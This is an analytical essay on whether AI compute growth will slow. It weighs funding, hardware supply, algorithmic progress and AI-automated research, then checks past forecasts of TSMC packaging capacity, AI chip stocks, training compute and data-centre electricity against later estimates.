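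Progress from scaling up reinforcement learning soon requires far more hardware than it did at first. If pre-training uses 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning uses 0.1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 1.1 to 2, or by about 80%. The next tenfold increase raises it from 2 to 11, or by 450%.

Hardware is only part of Ord's case. He also argues that reinforcement learning works mainly for tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that improving results by letting models compute for longer becomes very expensive. He notes that a benchmark that ignores cost might not show the slowdown.

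*Slowdown After 2028* puts more emphasis on funding limits. A leading training system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and was set to cost $22–35 billion in 2026, a roughly sixfold increase. Two more increases of that size would raise the cost to about $150 billion in 2028 and $900 billion in 2030. Without a transformative commercial success, training compute would grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Matching the progress of the six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years.

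#### Could algorithms make up the difference?

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* argues that effective compute would keep growing quickly even if AI's share of the economy stopped rising. Algorithms would still improve about 3-fold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, for a combined 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years.

The reply assumes that algorithms would improve as fast as before even though developers added far less compute for experiments. If algorithmic progress depends only on compute, and its past rate relied on 4-fold yearly growth in compute, it would slow to about 1.3-fold a year, and a tenfold gain would take 3.8 years. If it also depends on a growing human workforce, the gain would take 2.4 years. Both times, and the reply's own estimate, are longer than the 0.9 years implied by 12-fold growth, so the reply supports continued progress at a slower pace.

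In its paper, METR expects limits on compute to slow time horizon growth "somewhat" and more investment in algorithms to offset part of the slowdown.

#### Could money increase the hardware supply?

*Slowdown After 2028* says that avoiding a slowdown depends on commercial success. According to AI Futures Project, Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the group expects slower growth from now on.

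Money can't quickly shorten the lead times for new fabs and memory plants, so they will add little output before 2029. Until then, the leading developers can use extra revenue mainly to take a larger share of the existing supply. Strong revenue is therefore better evidence against a long slowdown in the 2030s than against a temporary one before 2029.

#### Could AI researchers replace experimental compute?

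METR's paper expects substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours. The effect on progress depends on how well research labour can substitute for compute. Economists often describe this with

research output = (αL^ρ + (1−α)E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), measures how easily one input replaces the other. The Cobb-Douglas function is the special case in which it equals 1. Suppose AI increases research labour a thousandfold while experimental compute stays the same. With α = 0.67:

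| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3-fold |
| 1 | 102-fold |
| 2 | 463-fold |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited extra labour can't raise output much more than threefold. These cases are hard to tell apart using past data, because developers' compute and workforces have grown together.

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main model that compute is the only input, so AI researchers can't speed up progress at all. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself faster and faster without more hardware. Their estimates with labour included allow a rough check. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the amount of AI labour rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, since better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. With compute fixed, progress accelerates only if

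α × (λ ÷ β) > 1

With their values, the product is 0.67 × 0.95 = 0.64, so each doubling of efficiency would take longer than the last. Even if research needed no compute (α = 1), the product would be 0.95, just under the threshold.

AI researchers might become more skilled as well as more numerous, and the AI Futures Project models this skill as research taste. In its median case from December 2025, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. In 38% of its simulations, the doublings got faster. Both analyses therefore find self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware less likely than not, but neither uses direct measurements of how AI researchers perform when experimental compute is scarce.

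A developer could measure this more directly by giving comparable research teams different amounts of compute and AI assistance, then comparing how much each team improved a model. If teams with plenty of AI help but little compute kept up with the others, hardware limits would delay progress much less than Whitfill and colleagues calculate.

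## How earlier hardware forecasts turned out

Some forecasts of computing hardware and its electricity use are now old enough to check. A fair check needs an independent estimate of the same quantity at the same date, which is hard to find. For example, a forecast of TSMC's packaging capacity in December shouldn't be compared with a yearly average or a world total. And because TSMC doesn't publish its capacity, analysts estimate it partly from the company's expansion plans, which forecasters also used.

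Most of the outcomes below are also estimates, so a gap of 10% or 20% between forecast and outcome may come from an error in the outcome estimate, not in the forecast.

The four cases cover different parts of the hardware chain. In August 2024, Epoch AI reported that TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026. In April 2025, Dean forecast the production and stock of AI chips for *AI 2027*. In *AI and Compute* (2022), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser argued that cost and chip supply would force growth in training compute to slow. In a 1999 *Forbes* article, Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed that the internet already used 8% of American electricity and that half the grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade.

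| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC packaging, end of 2026 | 84,000–90,000 wafers a month | 90,000–130,000 | Demand, which led TSMC to add more capacity |
| AI chips produced in 2025 | 11 million H100e | About 13 million | Demand |
| Stock of AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, 12–16 million running | Definitions |
| Growth of training compute | Slower than 11.5-fold a year | About 5-fold a year since 2020 | Correct, but the old trend had already ended |
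| Computing's share of US electricity, about 2009 | Half | Far less: data centres used about 2% in 2010 | A wrong starting figure, then efficiency |

### Packaging capacity

Epoch AI's 2024 study projected that TSMC would reach 33,000 to 35,000 wafers a month by the end of that year. Growth of 60% a year would raise this to 84,000 to 90,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 (1.6² = 2.56 times as many).

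Every recent estimate is at least that high. Epoch AI's benchmarks for the end of 2026 are 90,000 to 110,000. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates, collected by TrendForce, of over 106,000 in 2026. The highest figure, 130,000, appears in both AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) and TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026). Both took it from the Taiwanese press, so it probably has a single source. All these estimates were made before the end of 2026.

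An analyst can divide the error between the starting point and the growth rate:

outcome ÷ forecast = (actual start ÷ assumed start) × (actual growth ÷ assumed growth)

Analysts later estimated that capacity at the end of 2024 was about 37,500 wafers a month, compared with the forecast's middle value of 34,000.

| Capacity at end of 2026 | Outcome ÷ forecast | Due to the starting point | Due to growth |
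|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| 130,000 | 1.49 | 1.10 | 1.35 |

If the true figure is 100,000, capacity grew by 63% a year, almost exactly as planned, and most of the error comes from the starting value, which Epoch AI published only four months ahead. If the true figure is 130,000, capacity grew by 86% a year, and the faster growth accounts for most of the error.

Dean expected TSMC to beat its plan and double its capacity every year. Doubling twice from 34,000–37,500 wafers would give 136,000–150,000, which is above the highest estimate. TSMC therefore seems to have built more than it planned but less than Dean expected.

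Demand is the most likely reason for the extra capacity. A TSMC executive said that by July 2026 the company's estimate of the manufacturing equipment it would need had risen to 1.9 times the original figure in about six months. That estimate covers more than packaging, but packaging was also in short supply. Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, reports that TSMC's chief executive still described the packaging supply as "extremely tight" in July. TSMC couldn't add capacity immediately because packaging equipment took up to eight months to arrive.

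Because packages are getting larger, the number of packaged chips grows more slowly than the number of wafers. If TSMC had made only H100-sized packages in 2024 and only B200s in 2026, an increase from 34,000 to 100,000 wafers a month would have raised output from about 1 million packages to 1.5 million, though the number of logic dies would still have tripled. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (2026), TSMC has since started mass production of packages more than 50% larger than the B200's. Forecasts of packaging capacity should therefore be checked in wafers, and forecasts of computing power should be checked separately, in H100e.

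Substitution has had little effect on this comparison so far but will matter more in later years. TecnoAndroid cites estimates that Intel's competing technology will provide the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. An accurate forecast of TSMC's capacity could then understate world capacity.

### *AI 2027*'s chip forecast

Dean forecast that manufacturers would make 11 million H100 equivalents in 2025 and that the world's stock would reach 18 million by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that designers had sold about 20 million by then and that the stock had tripled during the year. These estimates imply that the stock was about 6.7 million at the start of 2025 and that designers sold about 13.3 million during the year.

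Dean's stock forecast was closer than his production forecast because some of the errors cancelled out. All figures are in millions of H100e.

| | Dean | Epoch AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at end of 2024 | 8.5 | 6.7 | −1.8 |
| Added in 2025 | 11 | 13.3 | +2.3 |
| Retired in 2025 | 1.5 | Not counted | +1.5 |
| Stock at end of 2025 | 18 | 20 | +2.0 |

Dean started with too large a stock and then added too few chips. If he had started from Epoch AI's figure, he would have forecast about 16 million.

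Whether Dean's estimate of the chip stock was too low or too high depends on what he meant by chips "available". It is 10% below the number sold. Compared with the number running, it is 13% too high if installation took one quarter, or 50% too high if it took two. Epoch AI notes that the cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install hardware in May 2025 but only weeks by late 2025. This favours the shorter delay, although Nvidia sometimes records a sale before the cloud company has received the chips.

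Differences in which chips are counted matter less. Dean counts only chips with at least a quarter of the H100's processing performance, which excludes Nvidia's H20 and Google's TPU v5e, while Epoch AI includes both. At 0.15 H100e each, the 350,000 H20s that Nvidia had been selling per quarter equal only about 50,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's estimates are largely independent of Dean's forecast, since Epoch AI works from companies' revenue and prices while Dean worked from packaging and memory plans. However, Dean checked his figures for the start of 2024 against earlier Epoch AI estimates and gave feedback on the newsletter in which Epoch AI published the 20 million figure.

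AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review of the group's own forecast, judged that compute growth was "mostly on pace", with a possible exception for the largest training run. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions it graded were about compute. Its finding agrees with the comparison above, but 2025 was an easy test for Dean's model. Dean published in April 2025, when a quarter of the year was over, and doubling his figure for 2024 production would have given 10 million H100e, close to his forecast of 11 million.

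#### Errors hidden by the world total

Dean's forecasts for individual companies were less accurate than his forecast for the world. The table compares Epoch AI's figures with his forecasts, which are his estimates for the end of 2024 plus the gains he forecast for 2025. Epoch AI's figure for xAI is what the company used, while the other figures are what each company owned.

| | Forecast for end of 2025 (million H100e) | Epoch AI's estimate (million H100e) | Outcome compared with forecast |
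|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.0 | 5 | +25% |
| Meta | 2.7 | 2.3 | −15% |
| xAI | 1.5 | 0.6 | −60% |

The forecast for xAI relied on the company's announcement that it would spend about $30 billion on AI servers in 2025. At Dean's assumed price, this would have bought 1.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The company spent less, paid more per H100e or received its chips later than he expected. An error of this size hardly affects a world total of 20 million, but it would badly distort a forecast of the largest model xAI could train.

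Dean's power forecast was far less accurate than his chip forecast. He expected AI data centres to need 15 GW in 2025, or about 750 watts per H100e. Epoch AI estimates 30 GW for all the chips sold through 2025, or 1,500 watts per H100e. According to its first release of sales data, the chips alone were rated at over 10 GW for more than 15 million H100e, or roughly 670 watts each, so Dean's figure left very little for servers, networking and cooling.

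Different definitions may again explain part of the gap, since the IEA estimated that AI-focused data centres used 18 GW on average, which is much closer to 15 GW. But if Dean meant the capacity that sites need, he overestimated their efficiency by a factor of two. If his 2027 forecast contains the same error, 100 million H100e would need about 120 GW rather than 62 GW.

### CSET's warning about training compute

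In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, an 11.5-fold increase each year. Lohn and Musser calculated that if this trend continued, then before 2030 the largest run would cost more than the annual output of the US economy. It would also need more chips than manufacturers were likely to supply. They expected growth in compute to slow and progress to depend more on better algorithms.

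Training compute has grown much more slowly than 11.5-fold a year, the rate implied by a doubling every 3.4 months. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the largest known run, Grok 4's in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after GPT-3, the largest run would have reached roughly 10²⁹ FLOP by the time of Grok 4, about 200 times what Grok 4 used.

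The 3.4-month doubling trend had already ended when CSET published its report. The last point on OpenAI's trend was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in 2017. Two and a half years later, GPT-3 used at most about twice as much compute, while the trend predicted over 500 times as much. CSET was right that the trend couldn't continue, but the slowdown came too early to have been caused by the limits in its report.

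Growth after 2022 is a better test of the limits from cost and chip supply. Compute for the largest training runs grew about 4.4-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 4-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. The difference is small and based on three uncertain estimates. Those limits did not slow growth much in the first three years after CSET's report.

One reason is that demand rose sharply. ChatGPT came out ten months after the report, and AI companies then raised far more money for hardware than they had before. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports how they used it. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of chips in the leading machines grew 1.6-fold a year, while the performance of each chip also grew 1.6-fold. Together these give

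1.6 × 1.6 ≈ 2.6-fold a year

in computing power. Growth of 5-fold in training compute therefore needed almost another doubling each year from other sources. Developers ran training for longer, switched to shorter number formats and may have used more of each machine.

Chip supply was also more flexible than it seemed, because AI chip designers could take advanced wafers from other products.

CSET's prediction might yet come true for a different reason. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's best guess, with what it described as extremely wide uncertainty, was that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Total compute was still growing quickly, so if the largest run had stopped growing, the cause was more likely developers' choices about how to use their chips than a chip shortage.

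### Data-centre electricity

The error in the *Forbes* article began with its estimate of current electricity use. Huber and Mills assumed that a typical personal computer and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, but a desktop computer and monitor of the time drew well under 200. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory concluded that the calculation overstated the internet's electricity use about eightfold. A later study from the same laboratory found that all office and network equipment used about 2% of American electricity, or 3% including telecommunications and the manufacture of electronics.

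Huber and Mills estimated that all computing used 13% of the grid's electricity. To reach half in ten years, that share would have had to grow nearly fourfold. The same growth from the laboratory's estimate of 3% would have given only about 12%. Most of the forecast's error was therefore in its starting estimate, which did not depend on predicting how efficient computers would become.

Efficiency became the main issue in the next decade. In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), Eric Masanet and colleagues, including Koomey, estimated that the world's data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, while the amount of computing they did grew about 6.5-fold. If energy use had grown in proportion, it would have reached about 1,260 TWh.

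The energy needed for each unit of computing fell by about 20% a year. Servers became more efficient, and operators used software to run several jobs on one server instead of leaving many servers mostly idle. Companies also moved work from small server rooms to large cloud data centres, which needed much less power for cooling. The decline was partly a one-time gain, because a company can't repeat the savings from closing an inefficient server room.

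Forecasters who expected data centres' energy use to stay flat underestimated it. In 2016, Berkeley Lab projected that American data centres would use about 73 TWh in 2020, barely more than in 2014. It later estimated that they used 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023.

The IEA estimates that data centres worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. Compared with Masanet and colleagues' estimate for 2018, that is growth of about 13% a year, up from less than 1% a year between 2010 and 2018. The two estimates use somewhat different methods, but the differences in method are unlikely to explain such a large change.

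AI is only part of the explanation. Data centres not focused on AI used 330 TWh in 2025, so energy use would have grown by about 7% a year since 2018 even without the AI-focused sites. Efficiency gains were no longer keeping up with demand for ordinary computing, and AI added more demand.

AI's power demand has also grown faster than recent forecasts implied. Epoch AI's 2024 study started from 3 GW of AI computing equipment in North America at the end of 2023 and projected roughly tenfold growth by 2030, or 47% a year. That rate implies about 6.5 GW by the end of 2025. The AI chips in the United States at that point would have needed about 22 GW of site power at full speed, or about 16 GW for the computing equipment alone, excluding cooling and electrical losses. If a fifth of the chips were not yet installed, the rest would have needed about 13 GW, twice the projected amount.

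Epoch AI did not publish a forecast for 2025, so this tests only the path that its deliberately cautious projection implied.

### Do the errors lean one way?

Recent forecasts have mostly been too low. TSMC built more packaging capacity than planned, factories made more chips than Dean expected, and both Dean and Epoch AI seem to have underestimated AI's power demand. CSET expected cost and chip supply to become serious limits sooner than they did. Forecasts of the internet's electricity use from around 1999, however, were much too high.

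If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, four independent forecasts would all err in the same direction one time in eight. Four such errors would be weak evidence of bias even if the recent cases were independent. They aren't, because the boom in AI spending affected all of them, which makes them closer to one observation than to four.

The errors of 2024 and 2025 were underestimates, but forecasts made before a downturn would probably be too high. In 2023, memory went unsold and TSMC lines sat idle because the industry had overestimated demand for phones and computers. Raising every estimate to correct for the errors of 2024 and 2025 would make the next overestimate of this kind larger.

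The choice of cases also affects the result. Analysts still discuss the *Forbes* article because it was so wrong, while few people remember ordinary forecasts that were about right. The recent forecasts in this comparison come from people who expected AI to be important enough to model in detail. Most others in 2022 would probably have predicted even less growth.

Older forecasts of AI progress offer some evidence that algorithmic efficiency is harder to predict than hardware. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated when developers could afford the compute for human-level AI, and Davidson's later model used a similar approach. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the writer Scott Alexander, which found that both were fairly close on spending and compute per dollar. It found that their main error was in algorithms,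 where they assumed efficiency would improve by 30% a year and it improved by about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to 3.7-fold and 243-fold improvements, a far larger gap than any of the recent hardware errors above.

Forecasts of packaging capacity in 2027 will soon provide another test, if analysts can agree on what the figures measure. Morgan Stanley forecast 160,000 to 170,000 wafers a month. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports market talk of at least 200,000, and TrendForce's sources give a target of 227,000. The highest and lowest forecasts could both be right if the highest is for December and the lowest is an average for the year. If capacity rose steadily from 106,000 at the start of the year to 227,000 at the end, the average would be about 167,000, which is within Morgan Stanley's range.
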